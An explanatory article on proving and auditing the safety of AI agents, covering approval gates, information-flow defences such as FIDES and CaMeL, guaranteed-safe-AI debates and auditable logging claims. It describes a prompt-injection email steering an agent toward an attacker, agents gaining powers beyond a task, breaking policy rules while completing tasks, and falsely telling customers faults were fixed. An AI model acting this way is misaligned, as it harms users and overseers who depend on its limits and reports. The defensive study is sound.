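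The firm needs statement 1 only because the proof fails without it. If statement 2 were the only assumption, A might contain a pair that nobody had approved, and the gate would then send an unapproved file. Finding such extra statements is a large part of proving programs correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes language models as well suited to suggesting them, since the verifier rejects any suggestion that is false or that does not carry over from one step to the next.

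Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for writing access rules, is a practical example of what people have proved about a gate's rules. Each rule permits or forbids certain actions by certain users on certain resources. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, and refuses it otherwise. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the firm's software would have to supply the list of earlier approvals for Cedar to apply the approval rule.

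Cedar's developers report a sound and complete translation of its rules into formulas for an SMT solver. Suppose the firm tidies up its access rules and wants to be certain that nobody has gained or lost a permission. The solver searches for any request, with any supporting data, that one version allows and the other refuses. If it reports that none exists, the two versions are equivalent. This proof covers every possible request, but it can't show that the old version was what the firm wanted.

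*Cedar* (2024) adds that the developers proved properties of the language's design in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, and the proofs apply to it only as far as it behaves like the Lean version. Even a proved property can surprise users. For example, Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when evaluated, so a "forbid" rule that fails this way does not block the request.

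### The flow of information

A gate that checks recipients and hashes can't detect why the agent proposed an action. A partner may have approved the draft for the lawyer, but a hostile email may have led the agent to send it now. Designs based on *information-flow control* address this with data labels like those in *The LLMbda Calculus*. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When data with different labels is combined, the result gets the more restrictive label, so a summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted.

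*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a system called FIDES. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the agent has read that email, its context is untrusted, and a policy engine outside the language model blocks any email to an external address.

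An agent that reads everything directly soon has an untrusted context and can do very little. FIDES therefore stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the main language model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the task depends on the contents, a second language model without any tools reads them and returns an answer in a fixed format. For the document agent, that answer might be limited to "supplier A" or "supplier B". A hostile web page could still influence the choice, but it could not add an instruction to send the fee schedule to someone.

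Costa and colleagues show formally which tasks need this second model. They call a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. An agent that never looks inside its variables can solve only data-independent tasks. "Forward the latest report to Ann" is data independent because the agent can pass on the report without reading it, but "Do the tasks on my to-do list" isn't, because the agent has to read the list.

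Their formal model treats the language model as a function from a conversation to a reply or a tool call. As in the proof about the gate, the guarantee comes from the labels and the policy engine, not from anything the language model has learned. The experimental results are consistent with this. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but all the designs they tested, including FIDES, let attacks through when the policy checks were off.

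Costa and colleagues say that such tracking can enforce safety properties and *explicit secrecy*. Explicit secrecy covers secrets that the agent copies or computes into something an outsider can see, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions, such as which of two harmless images it requested. They consider these properties enough to stop most practical attacks. They also assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and note that a model can misread an honest request and do similar damage without any attacker.

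CaMeL, an earlier design, likewise keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL treats the language model as a black box and decides whether to allow a tool call partly by where the data in it came from. Ordinary sandboxing lacks this information, so if a sandbox permits email at all, an attacker can get the agent to send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL's planning model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. The paper describes this as a weakness for proof, because Python features such as variables that change type while the program runs make it hard to establish in advance where data will flow.

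### The neural network itself

All these proofs treat the language model as a component that might output anything. Researchers can also try to prove properties of a neural network directly, and they compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks that each consist of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or find an input for which it fails.

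A typical condition is robustness to small changes. If a network f assigns an image x to a class, then for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs by more than ε,

class of f(x′) = class of f(x)

Testing cannot establish this because there are far too many such images, so many of the tools calculate bounds instead. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool passes such bounds from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the tool has proved the condition.

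Simple bounds are often too loose because they ignore connections between values. For example, a − a is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. When the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each. A common split is on whether a neuron of the kind above outputs zero or a positive number. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is another form of state explosion. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tighter bounds with this kind of splitting.

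The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Detecting collisions | 13,000 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and the property to be verified for a large network is not always demanding. Some of the VGGNet16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are the most relevant here, since language models have the same basic architecture. Because transformers are so hard to verify, those in the benchmark have only two or three layers and a replacement for one of the standard components. With these changes, they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

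A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as these transformers. Size is one obstacle, and specifying the property is another. It is easy to define "every image within ε of this one", but nobody has a comparable definition of "every email that contains a hidden instruction". The output condition is just as hard to define, because a formula would have to determine which replies are harmful.

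An agent also calls its model many times, and each output becomes part of the next input, along with any tool results. A proof about a single call would have to cover every context that can arise this way. *AgentVerify* adds that a proof about the network would cover only how it maps inputs to outputs, not the effects of the agent's actions.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates kinds of transformer to simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand, to predict what a given architecture can and cannot do. Such a result could show that no transformer of a certain design can solve some class of problems, but not that a particular trained model, asked to send the draft, will leave the fee schedule out of the message.

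## What a proof assumes, and whether agents can be proved safe

The proof about the firm's mail gate covers anything the language model might propose, but it assumes that files can leave only through the gate. A guarantee's *trusted base* is the set of components and assumptions that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The main dispute over whether anyone could prove a powerful AI system safe is about how much a trusted base can reasonably contain.

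### The trusted base of a gated agent

The guarantee for the document agent rests on five assumptions, and each can fail without any mistake in the proof.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The rule is the one the firm wants | The formula lets one approval cover repeated sendings, and the agent sends the draft again after the client has changed lawyers |
| Events mean what their labels say | Two contacts have the same name, and the log records the approval for the wrong one |
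| Every relevant call passes through the gate | The agent can also run scripts, and one of them uploads the file |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the send | The partner withdraws the approval while the message waits in a queue |
| The software and hardware underneath work correctly | The gate's database restores an old backup, including an approval that the partner had since withdrawn |

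The gap between checking and sending is easy to overlook because the proof treated them as a single step. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this gap for agents that acquire new resources, such as accounts or rented computers. Its design requires the component that carries out an action to check the current permissions again, use up a single-use permit and accept the action in one indivisible step. Its proofs do not apply to components that can't do this, such as a mail server that accepts a message and sends it later without repeating the check.

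This requirement is one of eleven assumptions behind the eight safety properties that Zhu and Wang prove. They also assume that every relevant operation goes through the declared gate, that the gate can recognise two names for the same account, and that a crash never leaves a database update half finished. If the gate lacks information about what a resource can do, it must assume the worst case or refuse. Their theorems don't cover side channels, social engineering or provider actions missing from the provider's records.

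The trusted base also includes the hardware. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A proof cannot make the firm more certain of the conclusion than it is of the assumptions. Suppose each of the five assumptions has at most a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 5%, whether or not the failures are related, so the yearly chance of an unapproved send is also at most 5%. To lower that figure, the firm has to make the assumptions less likely to fail, because the proof itself is already certain.

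### What a valid transaction leaves open

A gate can check everything about a call and still miss what the call produces. In Zhu and Wang's main example, a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The agent orders it, the payment is correct and the provider delivers, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Every check on the transaction passes, even though the agent gains powers the task didn't allow.

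Zhu and Wang set out what each kind of check decides and which question remains:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization of the call | The agent may make this request | What powers the returned resource carries |
| Order and payment | The order, amount and payee are the authorised ones | Whether the agent may use what it bought |
| Budget | The agent had the funds or other resources it spent | Whether a free resource gives the agent new powers |
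| Tool definition | The tool is the one the firm approved | What the tool created when the agent called it |

Two further cases involve no overspending. An agent could enrol four free workers under four aliases when the task allows only one. It could also get a refund for a credential that still works, and so keep the power the credential grants.

Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor limited to transaction records cannot reliably decide whether an agent may use a new resource, if resources with identical records can give the agent different powers. Huang's argument about identical logs leads to the same conclusion. Zhu and Wang's gate therefore keeps each new resource in a vault, reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do, and releases it only if the agent's combined powers stay within the task's limits.

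In tests, a reference version of this gate accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang set these cases in advance, so the result shows that the design handles problems its designers foresaw. It is less clear whether providers supply good enough records, because none of the 32 items that Zhu and Wang audited from five outside sources contained everything needed for the decision.

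### Four kinds of support for an assumption

Since a firm can't prove most of its assumptions, it needs to record what supports each one. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of support. The examples here apply them to the mail gate.

| Kind of support | Example for the mail gate |
|---|---|
| Proof | A proof that the gate's program refuses every send without a matching approval |
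| Data | A sample of 3,000 messages in which the logged recipient was always the real one |
| Authorised decision | The managing partner's signed list of people who may approve attachments |
| Engineering judgement | A review of the agent's permissions that found no other way to send files |

Tan says that only a proof "discharges" an assumption. The other methods leave it "satisfied with stated evidence", and that evidence can be wrong. For example, the signed list shows who made the decision but not whether it was good.

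Tan also separates two questions that people tend to merge when they call a checker reliable. The checker is *sound* if every message it accepts satisfies the formula the firm has approved, and engineers can sometimes prove this. The formula has *fidelity* if it captures the firm's rule, which the mistranslated formulas did not. Approving a formula records the firm's decision but doesn't prove fidelity, and the firm usually has only reviews and examples to judge it by.

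Tan applied the scheme to the design of part of an aircraft wing, which he divided into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. Other software then calculated the stresses. The values looked good, but there was too little evidence that they had settled as the calculation's grid became finer. Tan had required that evidence in advance, so he did not record a pass and referred the question to engineering judgement.

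The firm could treat its gate the same way. If nobody has reviewed the agent's permissions since it received a new tool, the firm should stop claiming the guarantee until someone does, even if nothing has leaked. Tan's wing study is a single case that he ran himself, so it illustrates the scheme but doesn't show that the scheme prevents failures.

### Bugs in verified systems

Some of the best evidence on how trusted bases fail comes from distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems that other researchers had verified. They found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return wrong results. In one system, a duplicated network packet could break the consistency that its developers had proved.

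The 16 bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the interfaces between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols, so verification seems to have worked where engineers applied it. The remaining faults lay in a small part of the trusted base, which made them easier to look for. A testing tool aimed at those interfaces detected 13 of the bugs.

Three research systems are too few to estimate how often verified software fails, but the study suggests where a firm should test. For the mail gate, the likely places are the code that computes a file's hash, the adapter that turns tool calls into events, and the connection to the mail server, none of which appears in the inductive proof.

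### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The proofs discussed here have the form A → φ, where A describes how the environment behaves and φ is the property. Testing can check A only before deployment. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, propose checking it while the system runs. An engineer writes the assumptions down once, and software translates them into both the model for the proof and a monitor for the real environment. The engineer doesn't have to keep two versions consistent by hand, but the translation software must be trusted. Ferrando and colleagues left for future work a proof that the translation is faithful.

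Ferrando and colleagues tried this on the cruise control from the previous section. The original program brakes when conditions become unsafe, even if the driver is accelerating. They changed it so that the car no longer overrides the driver. The property they had proved, that the car will eventually be safe or braking, does not hold for the new program in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. It does hold if drivers accelerate only when that is safe.

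In a simulator, a driver who broke this assumption could crash the car. The monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which showed that the proof, though still correct, no longer applied to this drive.

If the alarm comes during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. If it comes during operation, the system can hand control to a person or a backup system. Neither response is certain to prevent harm, since an alarm that coincides with the dangerous act may leave no time to react. Some alarms will also be unnecessary. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a driver who presses both pedals violates an assumption but may not cause a crash, and they left separating dangerous violations from harmless ones to later work. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues,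 2021) adds a simpler language for writing assumptions and also applies the method to a simulated Mars rover.

The firm could monitor the assumption that every file passes through the gate by comparing the gate's log with network records of outgoing files. A file that appears only in the network records must have left by another route. If the agent used a script to upload files, this check would reveal it after the first use, but one file would already have left. The records must come from equipment that the agent cannot alter, and the comparison must not reuse the gate's code, or it could repeat the gate's mistakes. The comparison cannot show whether the firm chose the right rule.

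### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about far more than attachments. Their goal is an AI system that comes with a quantitative guarantee against causing harm, and they propose to build the guarantee from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
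- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it does not.

Unlike the proofs about gates, this approach uses a world model. The statement "no file leaves without approval" relates the gate's inputs to its outputs, and engineers can describe both exactly. Whether "no client suffers from a disclosure" is true depends on who reads the file and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, one can verify only the first kind of statement.

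They offer a research agenda and do not claim to have built such a system for a general-purpose agent. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's employer at the time, began a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to pursue the approach. The argument has six premises:

1. Some AI systems will be dangerous enough to need the safety standards that apply to aircraft and nuclear plants.
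2. Testing alone cannot meet those standards.
3. People can build a sufficiently accurate world model.
4. People can write a specification that captures the relevant harm.
5. People, with help from AI, can find the proof or the bound.
6. Operators can keep the deployed system within the conditions of the proof.

For the second premise, Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

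Critics reply that no technology comes with guarantees about physical outcomes. Cars and drones have estimated failure rates, mostly based on experience, and nobody proves that they will never hurt anyone. This objection counts against the advocates who promise proofs that an AI system can never do certain harmful things, but less against Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition accepts a bound on the probability of harm. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

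### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

The most serious objections concern the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such a demand as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A proof about harm to people would seem to need a model of the human body over months or years, and data about its initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

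Their first reply is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe for n steps in the model. The probability that it is safe in the real world is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | Steps (n) | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99% |
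| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

The formula is sound, but someone has to justify the value of ε. If the evidence for it is a record of correct predictions, the same arithmetic applies as in testing, and supporting an error rate of one in a million takes about three million steps without an error. Those steps must also resemble future steps, the same assumption that made testing inadequate. Shorter runs help, as the table shows, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes verification again.

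They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a system can do harm by predicting the results of one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every way harm could come about. A system can also do damage by accident, without predicting anything.

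A third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because regulators and outside experts can then challenge the assumptions, though stating them doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier could check safety for all of them, much as the proof about the gate allows any output from the language model. But if the set is large enough, the verifier cannot approve useful actions. For example, it cannot prove that any informative email is harmless if the reader might do anything with it.

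### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with the fourth premise. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and a measurable substitute for it may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute. Their scale of specifications runs from having none to a complete account of everything humans might want in every context, and they do not suggest that anyone is close to a complete account.

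They propose to begin with limited specifications. A DNA synthesis machine that provably refuses certain listed pathogens has a specification about as precise as the mail gate's, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider such machines achievable in the near term. However, the proof offers no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. Covering those requires a definition of "dangerous" and the biological knowledge to apply it.

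They add that AI systems could help by suggesting specifications and by finding cases where two versions of a specification conflict. The second method would find conflicts only between versions that somebody had thought to compare.

### Whether anyone can find the proof

Some people believe that mathematics rules out the fifth premise. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. Their argument relies on Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program t ever finishes. For any t, one can build a new program that runs t and then does something harmful if t finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could therefore solve the halting problem.

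*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects to popular accounts that took the original paper to show that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. If that were true, research on formal verification would be largely pointless. The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for *every* program. A checker can still accept the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, though it will refuse some safe ones. Engineers can also design systems so that proofs are easy to find, as with the mail gate.

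The practical obstacle has been the cost of expert labour. The case for guaranteed safety has improved on this point since 2024, as language models have become much better at formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training a system on mathematics and computer science alone, so that it could prove theorems while knowing little about the outside world. Critics doubt that such help would extend to world models and specifications. An AI system able to model biology or society well enough might itself need the guarantee, which would then come too late.

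### Keeping a deployed system within its proof

Even a complete proof applies only if it describes the machine that is actually running. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or states could check each other's proof certificates with little mutual trust. Checking a certificate is easy, but it is hard to establish that a distant data centre runs the certified system on unmodified hardware. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to do so. Critics conclude that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection, which companies may refuse and which creates its own security risks. As a partial answer, Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering.

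They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, as Ferrando and colleagues do for their cruise control. Switching the system off is not always safe, since a moving car needs a controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup as well, because both become part of the trusted base.

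The two sides come closest to agreeing on narrower uses of verification. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. It also argues that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes testing, and they expect the cost of verifying each new system to fall once the specifications and methods exist. They also value partial results, such as a login system that provably admits nobody without the right credentials, or a remote off-switch that provably works. Neither requires a model of society or a definition of harm, though a person would still have to recognise when to use the off-switch.

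## How to state a claim so that evidence can settle it

Few firms will try to prove anything about a model of the world. Most make smaller claims about their agents, in product documents or answers to customers, and many of these are too vague to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example "a person approves every external email". The firm that makes this claim has a document agent much like the one in the earlier examples. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails a file to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no record of one for that email. The claim doesn't specify whether such a click counts as approval, so this evidence can't settle whether the claim is false.

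### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao and colleagues call a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone looks at the records. They adapted the idea from professional assurance work, where a practitioner checks that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before accepting the job. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four. The email claim can specify all of them once someone rewrites it:

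| Element | The email claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: an email with an attachment may leave the firm only under a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before the agent sent it |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Obtainable records, with their writers | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
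| Decision rule | How the auditor gets from these records to a verdict |

A *grant* is a permission that the authorization server issues. P-7 resembles the approval rule used as an example so far, but it also defines what counts as an approval. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who read the original might have expected someone to look at every email.

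The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- *contradicted*, if the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy;
- *supported*, if they establish that the auditor has seen every such email and that each one complied;
- *undecidable* in all other cases, and the auditor then names the missing record.

A monitor often returns "undecided" because the agent's later actions may still settle the claim. Here, March is over, so "undecidable" means that the auditor lacks a record that could change the verdict.

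### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues follow the March claim through five states of evidence. They constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | An email on which all three logs agree: a person approved the grant, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient | This email complies |
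| C | The press email: the agent's log has a click in the chat window, the gateway's log has the delivery, and the server's complete log has no grant | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email for which the agent's log names no grant, while the server's log for that hour is missing after a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that lists three emails with attachments, and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

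The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do but not what it did. State B settles the claim for one email, and the auditor would need the same match for every other delivery in March before calling the claim supported.

In state C, the click shows only that somebody confirmed something under a user's account. Under a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which Zhao and colleagues quote, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". By contrast, the keyword monitor that Kekatos and colleagues tested counted a call to confirm_for_deletion as an approval. The verdict in state C does not show that the user didn't want to send the file, because the user may have intended to send it but never gone through the server.

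In State D the auditor also cannot find a grant, but the missing hour may have contained one, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

The agent may have sent the extra email in state E by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's mail account. The auditor could tell these cases apart if the gateway recorded which program had connected to it.

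This last possibility also matters for the press email. If people share the agent's account, the auditor cannot tell from the gateway's log alone whether the agent sent the file, and has to rely on the agent's entry. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. That is usually reasonable, because a team gains little by inventing its own violation, but faulty logging software could still attribute a person's email to the agent.

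### Why support needs a second writer

A single email was enough to contradict the March claim, but supporting it is harder. Zhao and colleagues prove that support requires three things agents often lack. Each proof uses the same reasoning as Huang's argument about runs with identical logs. Two possible histories of March leave the same records, but the claim is true in only one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

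**The auditor needs a record of actions that is independent of the agent.** Suppose the claim is that the agent sent no email without a grant, and the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log would be the same in both cases, so the auditor can't call the claim supported. The gateway's log would distinguish them because it would include the third email. Financial auditors similarly ask a company's bank or customers for confirmation and check the answers against the company's books.

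**Approval of the exact action.** Suppose the server's log records only that a partner approved an email at 10:02. The entry would be the same whether the partner approved the draft for the lawyer that the agent then sent or a different file, so the log must name the recipient and the file. The auditor also can't rely on an approval that only the agent recorded, because the agent's log could contain the same entry even if nobody approved anything. The IETF draft's minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a firm that logs only those fields could not support the claim that a partner approved the exact action.

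A claim about a log should cover its completeness as well as its integrity. If software signs the log and includes in each entry a hash of the previous one, and an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash, anyone can detect a later change to the entries. But these checks do not reveal an email that the agent never logged, because the remaining entries still pass. Zhao and colleagues cite a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain detected none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

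These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The gateway's log does not help if the agent can upload files with a script, and nobody can rule that out by reading the log. Whether a log is independent also depends on whom the auditor is checking. In the example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server, which is independent enough to check whether the agent's operators followed the policy. But if a client suspects the whole firm of hiding a leak, none of the firm's own logs is independent.

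Zhao and colleagues have not tested how well auditors perform with this method. They suggest testing this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting wrong verdicts.

They also apply the method to claims about evaluations, using their own benchmark, CatchBench, which scores methods for finding agents whose configuration gives them more privileges than their task needs. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, a set of five rules scored 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On two of the benchmark's six data sources, the five rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order of entries in the configuration got a perfect score, so results there reflect how the data was built. A vendor that reports a single score should therefore also give the result for each source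 and for a trivial method.

### What Article 12 requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require some of these records. Under its record-keeping rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation.

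Only remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, have minimum requirements for what their logs contain. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

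A document agent that only sends contracts may not count as high-risk. Even if it does, Article 12 does not specify who must write the log or whether an approval must name the file, so complying with it does not ensure that the firm's records can support the email claim. A firm could meet the general requirement with a log that the agent writes about itself, and the auditor would then be unable to settle the claim for the reason given above.

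*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that current logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. This reads more into the Article than its wording requires, but P-7's records have a similar gap, because they show that a partner approved a file without showing whether the partner opened it.

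### Four types of claim

The email claim needed three logs of the same kind of event. A firm usually also has proofs, test results and monitoring data, which differ in what they can establish. Huang sorts such evidence by the type of claim it supports:

| Type of claim | What it means | Example for the document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The property holds on every run of a named system, under stated assumptions | The proof that the mail gate never sends an unapproved file |
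| On a named test suite | The situation arose in the suite at least a set number of times, and the property never failed | No unapproved attachment in 300 test requests |
| Risk bound | The probability of a violation is below (or above) some value, with stated confidence and for a named distribution of runs | At most 1% of runs, if the 300 requests were a random sample of real ones |
| Descriptive | A measurement from which no conclusion about compliance follows | A monitor flagged 70% of recorded attacks |

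Huang then keeps a ledger of obligations. Each entry lists the system, the property, when it applies and the type of claim that would be enough to accept the obligation. An obligation is *established* if the evidence is of that type, concerns that system and rests on supported assumptions. It is *addressed but not established* if one of the firm's methods could settle it, but the evidence is missing, inadequate or contains a violation. It is *unaddressed* if none of the firm's methods could settle it.

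The telecom rule against restoring a line with an ended contract shows why an entry must name the system. The agent that Huang studied broke the rule in 30 runs, so the rule is not established for that agent. The rule holds exactly for the same agent behind a gate, provided every restoration goes through the gate. Under Huang's ledger, one can't combine this guarantee with the ungated agent's good results on other rules to claim that the gated agent follows them all, because nobody ran the gated agent. After a refusal, the gated agent might do something that the ungated agent never did.

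Evaluators can add risk bounds for the same system. Suppose tests show with 97.5% confidence that the agent sends an unapproved file in at most 1% of runs, and with the same confidence that it reveals a secret in the text of a message in at most 1%. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance that a run contains either violation is at most 2%. This holds whether or not the two violations tend to occur together.

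A bound on failed tasks does not give a bound on broken rules. Let F be the event that the agent fails its task and V the event that it breaks a rule. Then

Pr(V) ≤ Pr(F) + Pr(V and not F)

The last term covers runs in which the agent succeeds by breaking a rule. Testing task success more thoroughly gives no information about this term, so the firm has to measure it separately.

### What 456 telecom runs established

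Huang applied several methods to 456 recorded runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. They are more useful for showing what each method adds.

| Method | Runs it flags | Runs flagged so far by any method |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | 231 | 231 |
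| A checker for 19 policy rules | 338 | 391 |
| A checker for unsupported claims and actions | 117 | 401 |
| A monitor that predicts failure during the run | 183 | 407 |
| A gate for the rule on ended contracts, replayed on the recordings | 30 | 407 |

The benchmark checks the outcome. Of the 225 runs it scored as successes, 160 (71%) broke at least one of the 19 rules. A bound on task failure does not count these violations.

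The third method was a simple substitute for Huang's second layer of logic. It flagged 112 runs in which the agent told the customer that a fault was fixed without a healthy diagnostic result after the agent's last change, and five in which it sold a top-up without first reading that the data had run out. The monitor could react earlier than the other methods. In one failed run of 107 steps, it raised the alarm at step 4, although every individual action in the run had support.

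The gate mattered for the ledger because it turned a rule with 30 violations into an exact claim about a different system, the gated agent. It did not add any runs to the total.

At least one method flagged each of the 407 runs, but some may have been fine. The monitor alone flagged six runs that had passed the benchmark. Huang set the monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs, so all six could be mistakes. Some of the agent's unsupported claims also turned out to be true.

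### Why the unflagged runs may not comply

No method flagged the other 49 runs, but that does not show that the agent complied in them, because each method detects only particular faults. Huang left a twentieth rule out of the count, which forbids the agent to put text and a tool call in the same message. The agent broke this rule in 452 of the 456 runs, so it must have broken it in at least 45 of the 49. This breach is trivial, but a serious one would also have gone unnoticed if nobody had written a check for it.

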